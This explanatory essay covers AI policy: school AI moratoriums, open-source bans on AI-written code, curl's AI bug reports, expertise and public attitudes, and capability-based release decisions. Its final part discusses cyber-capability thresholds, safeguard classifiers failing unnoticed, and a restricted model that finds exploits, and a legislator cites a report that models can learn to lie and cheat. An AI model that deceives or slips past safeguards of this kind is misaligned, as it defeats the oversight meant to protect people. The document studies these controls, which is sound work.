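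A blanket rule still requires judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as generative AI. In Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026), Victor Lee, a Stanford professor of education, predicts "weird, unexpected edge cases". Canva and PowerPoint use generative AI to suggest layouts, and Google puts an AI summary above its search results. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the summary, but they can hardly avoid reading it. New York's stricter rule bans any product whose supplier can't switch the AI off. That rule is easy to apply, but it may remove useful software because of one minor feature.

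### What the districts knew

New York's leaders gave several reasons. At the press conference transcribed in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said that children learn by struggling with hard problems and that no chatbot can do this for them. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, compared AI to a stove, which a 16-year-old can learn to use safely but a six-year-old can't. He also raised concerns about privacy and suppliers' profits, and said the industry had sponsored the only studies he had seen that showed benefits for elementary and middle school pupils.

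Samuels's reason depends little on what the models can do. If a child learns to read by sounding out words, a model that reads perfectly doesn't help the child learn, and may be more tempting to use than one that reads badly. Mamdani's point about the studies does depend on what the models can do, because a good enough AI tutor would produce good results in independent trials.

The mayor had tried some of the trial tools with pupils that morning, and the city had listed more than 38 products whose AI it would disable or discontinue. The city therefore had some contact with current products, though a short demonstration is weak evidence of how much children learn. Jo Anne Simon, a state legislator who supports the policy, cited a recent METR report as evidence that models can learn to lie and cheat, but that has little bearing on whether a reading tutor helps a nine-year-old.

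The Los Angeles school district gave much less explanation for its moratorium. According to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026), senior administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a June school board vote to limit screen time, and board members learned of the moratorium at a committee meeting. The spokesperson said the restrictions would last while the district reviewed safeguards and the use of AI in teaching. A pending review is a reason to pause, but it is not a finding about what the models do.

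### What the Stanford review found

In November, two months after both decisions, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) updated a Stanford review of research on AI in schools. The collection held 1,686 papers at the end of June, but only 52 met the review's standard for testing cause and effect, up from 20 in the March edition. A language model screened the 868 papers published since then and passed 97 to human reviewers, who accepted 32. The reviewers acknowledge that the model may have discarded some good studies.

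Some pupils use AI to produce work, and others use it to learn. Evidence on the first use is mostly unfavorable. Brazilian undergraduates who had help from AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas in it. Beginner programmers in Canada who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but showed limited understanding of the code.

Another study compared two kinds of practice problem on an American mathematics platform. Students could easily paste problems written as text into a chatbot, but not problems that relied on graphs. After ChatGPT came out, they spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. In supervised tests, where using a chatbot would have been harder, they also did relatively worse on text problems. The study didn't observe anyone using ChatGPT, but cheating on the practice problems would explain both results.

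AI that explains, guides practice or gives feedback had mixed results. Several tools improved learning immediately, including ordinary chatbots that American college students used to study unfamiliar material. Others did no better than static reading or standard practice websites. In some American studies the gains lasted between three days and a week, but nobody has shown that they last much longer. Students also often reported a better experience with AI even when it hadn't helped them learn more, so their enthusiasm is a poor measure of learning, much as programmers' sense of their own speed was unreliable in METR's trial.

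Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to learn than when they use it to do their work for them, although neither use helps consistently. If that is right, a rule that allowed tutoring and forbade ghostwriting would be better in principle than a ban. However, the same chatbot can do both, and a teacher with thirty pupils can't watch every conversation. In the March edition, tools that gave step-by-step reasoning instead of answers looked more promising than general chatbots, which suggested a way round this problem. New York's choice of trial tools fits that finding, since none of them is a chatbot. The November update weakens the case a little, since it found that tools built for education don't always do better than general ones.

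Most of the evidence comes from universities, so it supports only limited conclusions about children. Only five of the 28 new studies of student use took place in American schools, and the March edition, the latest available when the districts decided, had none. Mamdani was therefore close to right about how little independent evidence there was for young children. But a lack of studies doesn't show that the tools fail, and the existing studies tested models that are already out of date.

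### Whether these bans meet the condition

For young children, V is probably small over a single year. Nobody has shown large, lasting gains for them, and they can still make up most of what they miss later. J would be high if thousands of teachers each had to judge every tool.

H is harder to estimate, because much of the harm happens at home. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of middle and high school students said they used AI for school. When a reporter pointed out that pupils use AI at home to cheat, Samuels replied that the city would support teachers and keep talking to parents. The Los Angeles rule doesn't cover pupils' own devices either, although the district can track what they do while logged into a school account. A ban of this kind prevents both good and bad uses in class.

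New York's rule for younger pupils probably meets the condition for a year, mainly because little is lost. A blanket rule is harder to justify for older pupils in Los Angeles. They are the most likely to have AI at home, they will soon encounter it at work, and the access they lost was already limited to approved tools.

Both districts set a date for recommendations, which guards against keeping a ban after the reasons for it no longer hold, but they may not have much new evidence by then. New York's trials involve only high school pupils, so they will provide little evidence about the grades under the moratorium. The city was still developing what it calls a limited evaluation plan, and a coalition of parents and teachers that supports the moratorium complained that the policy lacked measures for judging the tools. Los Angeles will learn even less from its own classrooms if no pupil there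 uses the tools. A small trial of tutoring in a few middle schools, with a comparison group, would fit Shah and colleagues' idea of cautious refusal and give both cities more evidence.

Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor quoted by Klein, hopes the moratoriums will lead to ideas for safe school products. The condition leaves out this benefit of acting as an institution. A district that buys for hundreds of thousands of pupils can make suppliers change what they sell, but only if it tells them what they would have to show.

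### Software projects that ban AI-written code

Open-source projects accept code changes from volunteers, many of them strangers. A model can produce a plausible change in a minute, but an experienced maintainer may need an hour to find out that it is wrong. Several projects have responded by banning model-generated changes.

| Project | Rule | Way to change it or get an exception |
|---|---|---|
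| Gentoo, a version of Linux | since April 2024, forbids content made with the help of AI language tools | the council can reconsider for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns |
| NetBSD, an operating system | since May 2024, presumes that AI-generated code is legally tainted | written approval from the core team |
| QEMU, which simulates computer hardware | since June 2025, declines changes believed to contain AI output | contributors can propose an exception on the mailing list |
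| Zig, a programming language | by November 2025, forbade language models for code changes, bug reports and comments | none in the rule itself |

Projects revise such rules often, so contributors should read the current text before submitting anything. Some of the bans are narrower than they sound. QEMU's rule let programmers use a model to research a problem or find a bug, as long as none of its output ended up in the code they submitted.

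Unlike a school, a project can't block models on its contributors' computers. It has to rely on their honesty and on maintainers' suspicions, and a careful programmer who edits a model's code can easily go unnoticed. The ban therefore tends to stop honest contributors, whose changes were probably the better ones. Its main advantage is that it lowers J, because a maintainer can close an obviously machine-written change without arguing about its merits.

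Other projects judge each contribution. Fedora, another version of Linux, decided in October 2025 to allow AI-assisted work if contributors disclose significant help and take responsibility for the result. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, adopted a similar rule in January 2026 that requires contributors to read and understand the model's output before asking anyone else to review it. These rules allow more of the good uses, but maintainers still have to work out whether the contributor understood the code.

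The bans at Gentoo and NetBSD date from before coding agents were in wide use. Gentoo's worry about quality was reasonable then but needs checking against the agents of late 2026. Better models don't resolve the copyright concerns, because contributors to QEMU must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and it would still be unclear who owns a model's output or whether it has copied someone else's. A court ruling might settle those issues. None of the four rules came with a fixed review date, but Gentoo's specifies what would reopen the question, which suits a legal doubt better than a date.

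Another reason for a ban would hold even if models improved. When maintainers review a beginner's clumsy change, they are partly training someone who may later help run the project. If a model wrote the change, the beginner may learn little from the review, even if the code is excellent.

### curl

The curl project makes a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and the tool runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained in January 2024 that people were sending in reports written by language models, which described nonexistent flaws in fluent and convincing detail.

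The problem had grown by July 2025, when Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the seven-person security team worked on each report, for half an hour to three hours each. If each of them spent an hour, the team worked about 70 hours for every real vulnerability it found.

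Those figures look like a strong argument for banning AI-assisted reports, but a ban would have blocked Joshua Rogers, a security researcher who was open about using AI. In September 2025, he sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools. Stenberg praised the findings highly, and by October the project had made about 50 fixes because of them. People sending invented flaws for money could have got around a ban by denying that they used AI.

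The curl project chose a different blanket rule. It had already begun asking reporters whether they had used AI and banning those who sent slop. At the end of January 2026, it stopped paying for any reports. This rule takes almost no effort to enforce, because nobody has to work out who used a model. It mainly discourages people who send in guesses hoping for a reward. But it also denies payment to honest researchers, some of whom may have stopped looking for flaws in curl, so this rule has a V too.

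By April 2026, Stenberg was saying that a flood of good reports, most of them made with AI, had largely replaced the slop. Ending the payments may have helped, but better models very probably did too. The team was still short of time, because real faults take work to confirm and fix, but that work now made curl safer. Stenberg had noticed the change within months without a review date, because his team read every report.

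## Technical knowledge, the right to be heard and policy views

Some enthusiasts conclude that people who do not use language models should have less influence over how society uses them. Whether technical knowledge entitles a person to more say is a separate question from whether people who gain such knowledge come to want different policies. If engineers and nurses wanted the same rules for AI, it would hardly matter whose views counted for more.

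### Doing the work and talking about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish three levels of expertise, which they drew from sociologists' attempts to study scientists. The AI examples are not from their paper.

| Level | What the person can do | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| No expertise | too little to hold a useful conversation with specialists | someone who has watched a few clips of chatbots failing |
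| Interactional expertise | talk competently with specialists about their work | a reporter who has covered AI laboratories for years |
| Contributory expertise | add to the work of the field | a researcher who trains or tests models |

Collins, who studied physicists searching for gravitational waves, is the standard example of interactional expertise. According to American Scientist, he learned to discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, although he could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics. This is a problem for the strong form of premise 3, which says that people must use the models to have accurate beliefs about them. A critic who refuses to use the models at all could learn about them the same way, by talking to the people who run them. But reading a few threads on X would not be enough, because this kind of learning takes long contact with specialists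 who are willing to talk.

Collins and Evans also deny that experience is enough for expertise. A person may have decades of experience lying in bed in the morning, but anyone could do it just as well on the first try. Much everyday use of chatbots is like this. Getting good work out of several agents at once does take skill, but that skill is in making software, and it does not make a programmer an expert on how companies train models or whom the models harm.

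The level of expertise a critic needs depends on the claim. Someone who says that no further training could ever make language models reliable needs contributory expertise, or help from someone who has it, because the claim is about unfinished research. Someone who says that a hospital's new AI system will miss tumours needs interactional expertise. They must be able to ask which patients the company tested it on and how many tumours it missed, and to notice an evasive answer. Someone who says that the company had no right to use patients' scans needs neither kind of expertise, but must know what the company did.

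The paper *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins's category puts activists, journalists, critics and sociologists on the same level. This is a fair worry about AI, because a campaigner who talks fluently about training may have learned it all from one company's staff, and listeners can easily mistake fluency for being right.

Most voters have to rely on what Collins and Evans call discrimination, a simpler kind of judgement that doesn't require understanding the science. They can ask whether a claim is consistent, whether the speaker has been reliable before, and whether the claim is suspiciously self-serving. Degrees are a poor guide to whom to trust. Collins and Evans treat scientists outside their own specialism as ordinary citizens, and note that they often feel more certain than the specialists do because they hear only simplified accounts of the research. A physicist or economist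 with firm opinions about language models therefore deserves no special deference.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986, thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Officials first said the fallout would have no effect. On 20 June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep from the area, and told farmers to expect the ban to last about three weeks. They then extended it indefinitely.

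In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, a study based on interviews with the farmers, the sociologist Brian Wynne explains that the scientists went wrong by relying on observations of alkaline clay soils, which hold caesium so tightly that plants cannot take it up. In the acid, peaty soil of the Cumbrian hills, caesium stays available to roots, so it kept passing into the grass and then into the lambs. Farmers who took the scientists' advice and kept their lambs ran short of grazing, then lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.

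The scientists also ignored the farmers' advice. They spread a mineral called bentonite on fenced plots and tested the sheep that grazed there, to find out whether it would lock up the caesium. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition if fenced in, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. Nisbet recounts in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that farmers, local officials and independent scientists did learn to work together over the 26 years the restrictions lasted.

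Other scholars have taken the farmers as an example of "lay expertise". Collins and Evans reject the phrase because they see the farmers as experts without certificates, a small group with long experience of sheep on that particular ground. The case does not support letting just anyone in Britain help design the experiment. The farmers were also not the best judges of everything. They could see the flaw in the fences, but explaining why the caesium had not gone away took soil chemistry. Many of them also accused the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to undermine hill farming. Wynne explains why they found this believable but does not show that it was true.

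The most useful lesson for AI is that only one side has to learn the other's language. The farmers did not need to study radiation, because the scientists could have learned enough about hill farming to use what the farmers knew. A company that sells a model to a hospital can likewise learn how nurses hand over patients at the end of a shift, so the nurses need not learn how the company trained the model. If the company won't do this, the nurses can find someone who can talk to both sides. Collins and Evans suggest that a Greenpeace scientist could have done this for the farmers. They also mention American AIDS activists, who learned the language of science themselves to influence clinical trials.

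### What Cohn lost by learning the language

Learning the specialists' language can also have drawbacks for a critic. In 1984 Carol Cohn, who thought American nuclear policy was badly misguided, attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy and then spent a year among analysts like those who taught it. She describes that year in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987).

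At first she asked well-informed questions in plain English, and the analysts treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she began to use phrases such as "escalation dominance", they gave her long and serious answers. But as she became more fluent, she found it harder to express her own ideas. The analysts had no word for peace, and their nearest term, "strategic stability", meant a balance of weapons. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

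In one of her examples, some analysts considered a world in which every missile carried a single warhead. It takes about two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo, so a country that struck first would use two missiles for each one it destroyed. The analysts concluded that the attacker would end up worse off than the victim. That is true if only missiles count, but the victim would have been hit by perhaps a thousand nuclear bombs, while the attacker's cities would still be standing.

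Cohn concluded that learning such a language changes how a person thinks as well as adding to what they know. Some people who refuse to use language models fear a similar effect. For example, a school board that spends a year learning to compare AI tutors by their accuracy may forget to ask whether nine-year-olds should spend more time at a screen.

Cohn's essay describes only her own experience, so it cannot show how often this happens. The analysts' theories were also unusually hard to check, because nobody had fought the kind of war they were modelling, and Cohn says they judged the theories by their internal logic. By contrast, anyone with access to a language model can test many claims about it within a day. AI also has several specialist languages. In *AI Risks* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observe that one faction describes the dangers in terms of safety, another ethics,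 and others security or economics. A critic has to choose which of these languages to learn first, and the choice will affect which dangers they hear about.

Cohn found the experience worthwhile and did not advise other critics to avoid it. It let her ask questions she could not have asked from outside and challenge the analysts' claim to be the only rational people in the debate. But she suspected that governments chose their weapons for quite different reasons and used strategic theory to justify the choice. If so, a critic who masters the theory gains less influence than they might hope. Similarly, a critic who learns about AI benchmarks could have little influence on a hospital that chose its system on price.

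### When a technical error matters

Americans have argued for years about whether people who want gun control must know gun terminology. In 2018 the journalist Adam Weinstein complained in *The Washington Post* about "gunsplaining", his word for dismissing supporters of gun control because they get a term wrong, such as by calling an AR-15 an assault rifle or confusing a clip with a magazine. According to the excerpts in the Washington Free Beacon, he thought gunsplainers always acted in bad faith.

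Britschgi (2018) replied in the *Reason* magazine article *In Defense of 'Gunsplaining'* that such errors do real damage once they get into law. After the Sandy Hook shooting of 2012, New York's legislature banned "muzzle breaks", which do not exist, when it meant muzzle brakes. A later bill in Congress was aimed at bump stocks, which make a semi-automatic rifle fire faster. But it covered any combination of parts designed to increase the rate of fire, which might have included heavier recoil springs.

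Britschgi points out that a federal judge struck down the provision with the misspelling, but in 2015 an appeals court held that none of the challenged parts of the New York law was too vague to enforce. The bump stock bill is a better example, because its drafters had not worked out which parts they wanted to ban, and correcting the spelling would not have fixed that.

This suggests a test that works for AI as well: correct the error and see whether the argument or the rule changes.

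| Error | What happens when someone corrects it | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "clip" for "magazine" while arguing for background checks | the argument stays the same | No |
| Believing that a standard AR-15 keeps firing while the trigger is held, and expecting a ban to remove such guns | the ban would achieve less than expected | Yes |
| Calling ChatGPT "an algorithm" while objecting that nobody asked authors for consent | the objection stays the same | No |
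| Believing that a model looks up its answers in stored articles, and writing a law that makes companies delete the articles | companies could obey the law and leave the model unchanged | Yes |
| Defining AI as "software that predicts text" in a law against automated hacking | the law would also cover a phone's autocomplete | Yes |

Definitions cause less trouble when they describe what a thing does. The Regulatory Review's *Defining "Assault Weapons"* (2018) contrasts "assault weapon" with "handgun", which refers to weapons that are easier to conceal and quicker to use. According to The Journalist's Resource, the Associated Press tells reporters to avoid "assault weapon" because the term conveys little about how the gun works.

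People who correct an error should say what difference it makes. Weinstein was annoyed by people who corrected "magazine" and then ignored the argument about background checks. The conservative writer David French, quoted in the John Locke Foundation's *The need for gunsplaining* (2018), defends correcting such errors and thinks ignorance about guns is the bigger problem, but he concedes that some gun owners use jargon to belittle people. Even a harmless error is a good reason to check a person's other claims before relying on them, since someone who gets easy facts wrong may have got harder ones wrong too.

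### Standing without expertise

A person has standing in a decision if they have a claim to be heard, whether or not they have technical knowledge. The democratic argument for standing is that people who have to live with a decision should help make it. An engineer can estimate how likely a nuclear reactor is to fail, but that estimate does not settle how much risk the neighbours should bear so that other people can have cheap electricity. Collins and Evans accept this. They separate the rights of people with a stake in a decision from rights based on expertise, and they recognise both. Experts have both kinds. An engineer at OpenAI and a bus driver each have one vote on how to share the gains from automation, even though the engineer may know far more about what GPT-6 can do.

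Even a translator who believes she lost commissions to a language model may not know the cause. Her clients know better than she does why they stopped hiring her, and some may have cut their budgets for other reasons. This affects her moral claim, since an AI company owes her less, or nothing, if it did not cause her loss. But she is a better judge of the quality of today's machine translations than most AI researchers.

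Standing entitles people to a hearing, but it does not make their factual claims true. A vote by Cumbria's farmers could not have changed how long the caesium stayed in the grass. People affected by a decision may also want opposite things. A radiologist may lose work to the same system that finds a patient's tumour early, and the patient is less likely than the radiologist to belong to an organisation that will speak for her.

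Another difficulty is deciding who counts as affected. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect had a right to take part in it, practically everyone in the world would have a vote on practically everything. Language models make it harder to draw the line, because a company in San Francisco can affect translators in Lisbon and call-centre workers in Manila. The principle that affected people should have a say is a good reason not to exclude people, but it gives little help in deciding how much weight each of them should have.

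### Whether knowledge changes attitudes

Many scientists and officials once assumed that people oppose new technologies because they do not understand them. Researchers call this the deficit model. If it were true of AI, opposition to AI should fade as people learned more about it.

In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) tested the idea with 193 national surveys from 40 countries, nearly all carried out between 1989 and 2004. The surveys measured knowledge with true-or-false statements, such as "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria", and also asked for opinions of science. The researchers calculated how well knowledge predicted opinion among people of the same age, sex and education.

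People who knew more about science were only slightly more enthusiastic about it. The average coefficient was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship. Roughly, someone who knew more about science than five-sixths of the population did would be expected to be at about the 53rd percentile in enthusiasm for it, rather than the 50th. General scientific knowledge was more strongly linked to opinions of science in general, at 0.14. Its link to opinions of genetically modified food was about zero, and its link to opinions of environmental science was slightly negative. People who knew more about genetics in particular did tend to think better of modified food, but the paper's figures imply a coefficient of only about 0.07.

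*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with about 149,000 people in 144 countries. People who knew more about science had more positive views of it in every country except Morocco. But the measure of knowledge was crude, since one of its three questions asked only whether the person had heard of a vaccine.

Knowledge can also go with disagreement. For *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults how serious a risk they thought climate change was. Those who scored best on science and mathematics were slightly less worried than average, although the deficit model predicts that they would be the most worried. They were also the most divided. Higher scores went with a little more concern among people with egalitarian values, and with less among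 people who favoured hierarchy and individualism. Kahan and colleagues explain this as a conflict of interest: one person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends can harm that person, so people use their reasoning to defend what their friends believe.

AI had not divided Americans as sharply by late 2026, when the backlash against data centres still crossed party lines. If opinions about AI come to signal party loyalty, teaching people more about it could divide them further.

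*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, by Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019), reports a survey of more than 2,000 adults in the United States and Europe. The strongest opponents scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge and rated their own understanding highest. AI enthusiasts may be tempted to quote this result, but the researchers did not find the same pattern for climate change, so it doesn't hold for every subject. More than nine in ten participants were at least somewhat opposed to modified food, so the study provides little evidence about whether the strongest supporters of such food are overconfident too.

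The evidence on AI itself points the other way. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) combined data from many countries with six further studies and found that people who understood AI less were usually more willing to use it. These people were more likely to find AI magical, though they did not think it was more capable or more ethical. The pattern reversed for tasks that do not seem to call for human qualities, such as analysing test results. So explaining how chatbots work may not lead more people to use them.

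These findings are all correlations. People who like science may read more about it, which would produce the same figures even if knowledge changed nobody's mind. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues found better evidence of a cause in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (2019). They taught students the science of genetic modification over five weeks, and the students came to think better of modified food and were more willing to eat it. This shows that knowledge can change attitudes to one technology, but it is weak evidence of what lessons on language models would do, because those would have to cover the models' security flaws as well as their proofs.

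Attitudes to a technology also differ from views about policy. A person may be happy to fly because aircraft are strictly regulated. American political consultants' support for regulating AI in campaigns held steady as their use of it grew, but this is weak evidence of how use affects people's views, because the consultants chose whether to use AI. Researchers could learn more by giving an AI agent to a random half of a group of non-users for a month, and asking both halves before and after which rules they want.

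### What AI experts want, and who becomes one

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024 and compared their views in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
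| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| More worried that government regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 58% | 56% |

The experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, but the two groups were almost equally likely to worry that regulation would be too weak. Giving the experts' views extra weight would therefore have done little to help opponents of regulation, at least in 2024.

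Knowledge may explain some of the experts' optimism, but so may the way Pew chose them. Pew found its experts among people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Someone who studied AI for a year, disliked where it was going and became a teacher would not have been on the list.

Selection can also create differences of opinion among experts. Suppose 100 optimists and 100 pessimists finish doctorates in AI. Seventy of the optimists and 30 of the pessimists take jobs at AI companies, and the rest stay at universities. Then 70% of company researchers would be optimists, compared with 30% of university researchers, even though nobody had learned anything new or changed their mind for money. In a Pew survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The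 survey cannot show how much of that gap comes from selection, pay, or what each group sees at work.

Deferring to the people with the most knowledge is awkward because those who see the newest models first mostly work for the companies that build them, and many own shares in those companies. Carlini is unusual mainly because he disclosed his interest at the start of a talk.

Even when we know that a person has an interest in a debate, we can't always tell which side it favours. Schneier and Sanders argue that leaders of the largest AI companies have asked for regulation that would protect their position, because start-ups could not afford to comply, while some investors in newer companies have fought it. A company can benefit from both hopes and fears about its product. It is therefore more useful to look for statements against the speaker's interest. When a sceptic like Marcus calls GPT-6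 Astra impressive, or Carlini complains that his own field neglects safety, the statement is stronger evidence than the same words from someone with an interest in saying them.

### Motivated reasoning on both sides

May's charge that academics and artists argue badly about AI because it threatens their livelihoods comes from an essay he wrote with three colleagues at Boston University. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who said that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. They argue that anxious and angry people use whatever arguments are easiest to find, and that newspapers and social media provide plenty. They add that people in some circles also treat opposition to AI as a sign of moral seriousness, and that anyone who defends AI risks being attacked by many people at once.

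The comparison to taxi drivers is more favorable to the critics than it sounds. Taxi drivers had good reason to dislike Uber, but they also knew before most people how it was affecting their earnings. Kumar and colleagues partly concede this when they call the critics experts and stakeholders in the institutions that AI may be damaging. They also accept that a biased person can have a good argument, and they go on to examine the critics' arguments.

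The essay does not measure the bias, however. A good test would compare people who know the same amount about AI but have different amounts to lose, such as illustrators and dentists, and see whether the illustrators accept worse arguments against it. The closest thing to evidence is the observation that people began to worry about data centres' effect on the environment only after AI had annoyed them for other reasons. But companies also started building data centres much faster when AI took off, which would explain the new worry without any bias.

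The same reasoning applies to enthusiasts. A programmer who has spent a year mastering agents would be disappointed to learn that they save no time. A consultant who sells AI training has a financial reason to believe in the technology, and an employee of an AI company may lose friends by doubting it. There is a market for their rationalisations too. Kumar and colleagues say that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have probably come to believe their own hype, but they give this one paragraph and spend most of the essay on the critics. They leave out ordinary users, who have less to gain than Altman but may still want to believe that their new skill is valuable. Wishful thinking may partly explain why METR's programmers misjudged their own speed, though bad memory could explain it too.

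Nobody has shown which side is more biased. Kahan and colleagues' work suggests that intelligence and education would not protect either side from bias, because clever people are good at defending what they already believe.

A reader can often find a mistake without knowing anyone's motives. Kumar and colleagues reply to the environmental objection that a text query uses between 0.3 and 3 watt-hours, so a year of heavy use produces about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with the average American's total of 14 tonnes. This is a good answer for someone who feels guilty about chatting with Claude, but supporters and opponents of AI could both point out that it is weaker for agents, which may call a model hundreds of times in one task. If each of 300 calls used as much energy as a text query, the task would use between 90 and 900 watt-hours.

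Kumar and colleagues tried to limit their biases by writing the essay as an "adversarial collaboration" among people whose views range from cautious optimism to extreme worry. The method is sensible, and more people on both sides should try it. But all four authors belong to the same university laboratory, and the method would be a harder test if they included an illustrator who had lost her clients and an engineer from OpenAI.

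## Basing safety and deployment decisions on measured capabilities

A company can't wait for enthusiasts and critics to agree about a model before releasing it, but it can test the model and say in advance which results would delay or limit the release. People outside the company can then argue about the tests and the limits, whether or not they use the model.

### From a test to a release decision

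Cyberattacks are one of the harms that grow as models improve. A company worried about them could take these steps.

1. Name the harm. Criminals might use the model to shut down a hospital's computers.
2. State the capability that the harm requires. The model would have to find unknown flaws in well-defended software and write code to exploit them, with little help from an expert.
3. Test for it. The testers switch off the safeguards, give the model good tools and allow many attempts, because some attackers will get past the safeguards and keep trying.
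4. Set a threshold before running the test, such as breaking into at least one of 20 up-to-date systems.
5. Attach safeguards to the result. If the model reaches the threshold, the company might restrict it to vetted users, or add classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests.

Only some of these steps are technical. Specialists have to design the test, but hospital patients are entitled to a say in choosing the threshold, just as people who live near a reactor are entitled to a say in decisions about its safety.

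A clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous but does not remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the testers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has the dangerous capability. Their test detects the capability 70% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance is still (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%. Releasing the model is worthwhile if:

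B > p × (1 − s) × D

B is the benefit of release, p is the chance that the model has the capability, D is the harm it would then do without safeguards, and s is the share of that harm the safeguards prevent. The table uses assumed values of B = 20 and D = 1,000.

| Test result | p | Harm that safeguards prevent | Expected harm | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | 7% | none | 70 | No |
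| Nothing found | 7% | 80% | 14 | Yes |
| Capability found | 100% | 80% | 200 | No |
| Capability found | 100% | 99% | 10 | Yes |

Once a test has found the capability, the decision depends almost entirely on the safeguards, which now have to prevent more than 98% of the harm. It is hard to know whether they do. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months. If attackers are equally active all year, a safeguard that stops 99% of the harm but fails for one month stops only about 91% over the year. In the last row, that would raise the expected harm from 10 to more than 90.

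### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated capability. Carlini writes such commitments for himself. In his example, he supports releasing models for anyone to download, as long as the models can't easily help someone produce something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. He recommends writing these commitments even to people who are sure that no model will ever be that dangerous. If they are wrong, they will already have decided what to do and won't lose time changing their minds.

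Companies need this discipline more than Carlini does. By the time a model reaches a threshold, the company has paid to train it and customers are waiting, so the threshold may start to look too cautious. Critics, on the other hand, are tempted to ask for more each time a model meets their demands.

Carlini's example would be hard to apply, because he doesn't say what counts as easy help or who would decide. Anthropic has had similar trouble with a written threshold for models that automate AI research, which might improve faster than anyone could test them. In February 2026, the company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence,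 including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field.

By August, Anthropic's best tests had become less useful because its models were scoring close to the maximum. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An if-then commitment does little good when well-informed people can't tell whether its condition has been met.

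Companies can also change their own commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for an update, such as a better test, but a commitment it can change by itself is weaker than a law.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it found thousands of serious flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was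 in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar models, and promised them up to $100 million in free use. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called this restricted release a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

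Ordinary users couldn't check Anthropic's claims because they couldn't use the model. The partners could, though they were also receiving free credits. Maintainers could check the flaws in their own software, and Anthropic said they had patched the ones it described in detail. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April, but a match won't prove that the flaw was real or serious. The company also issued a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

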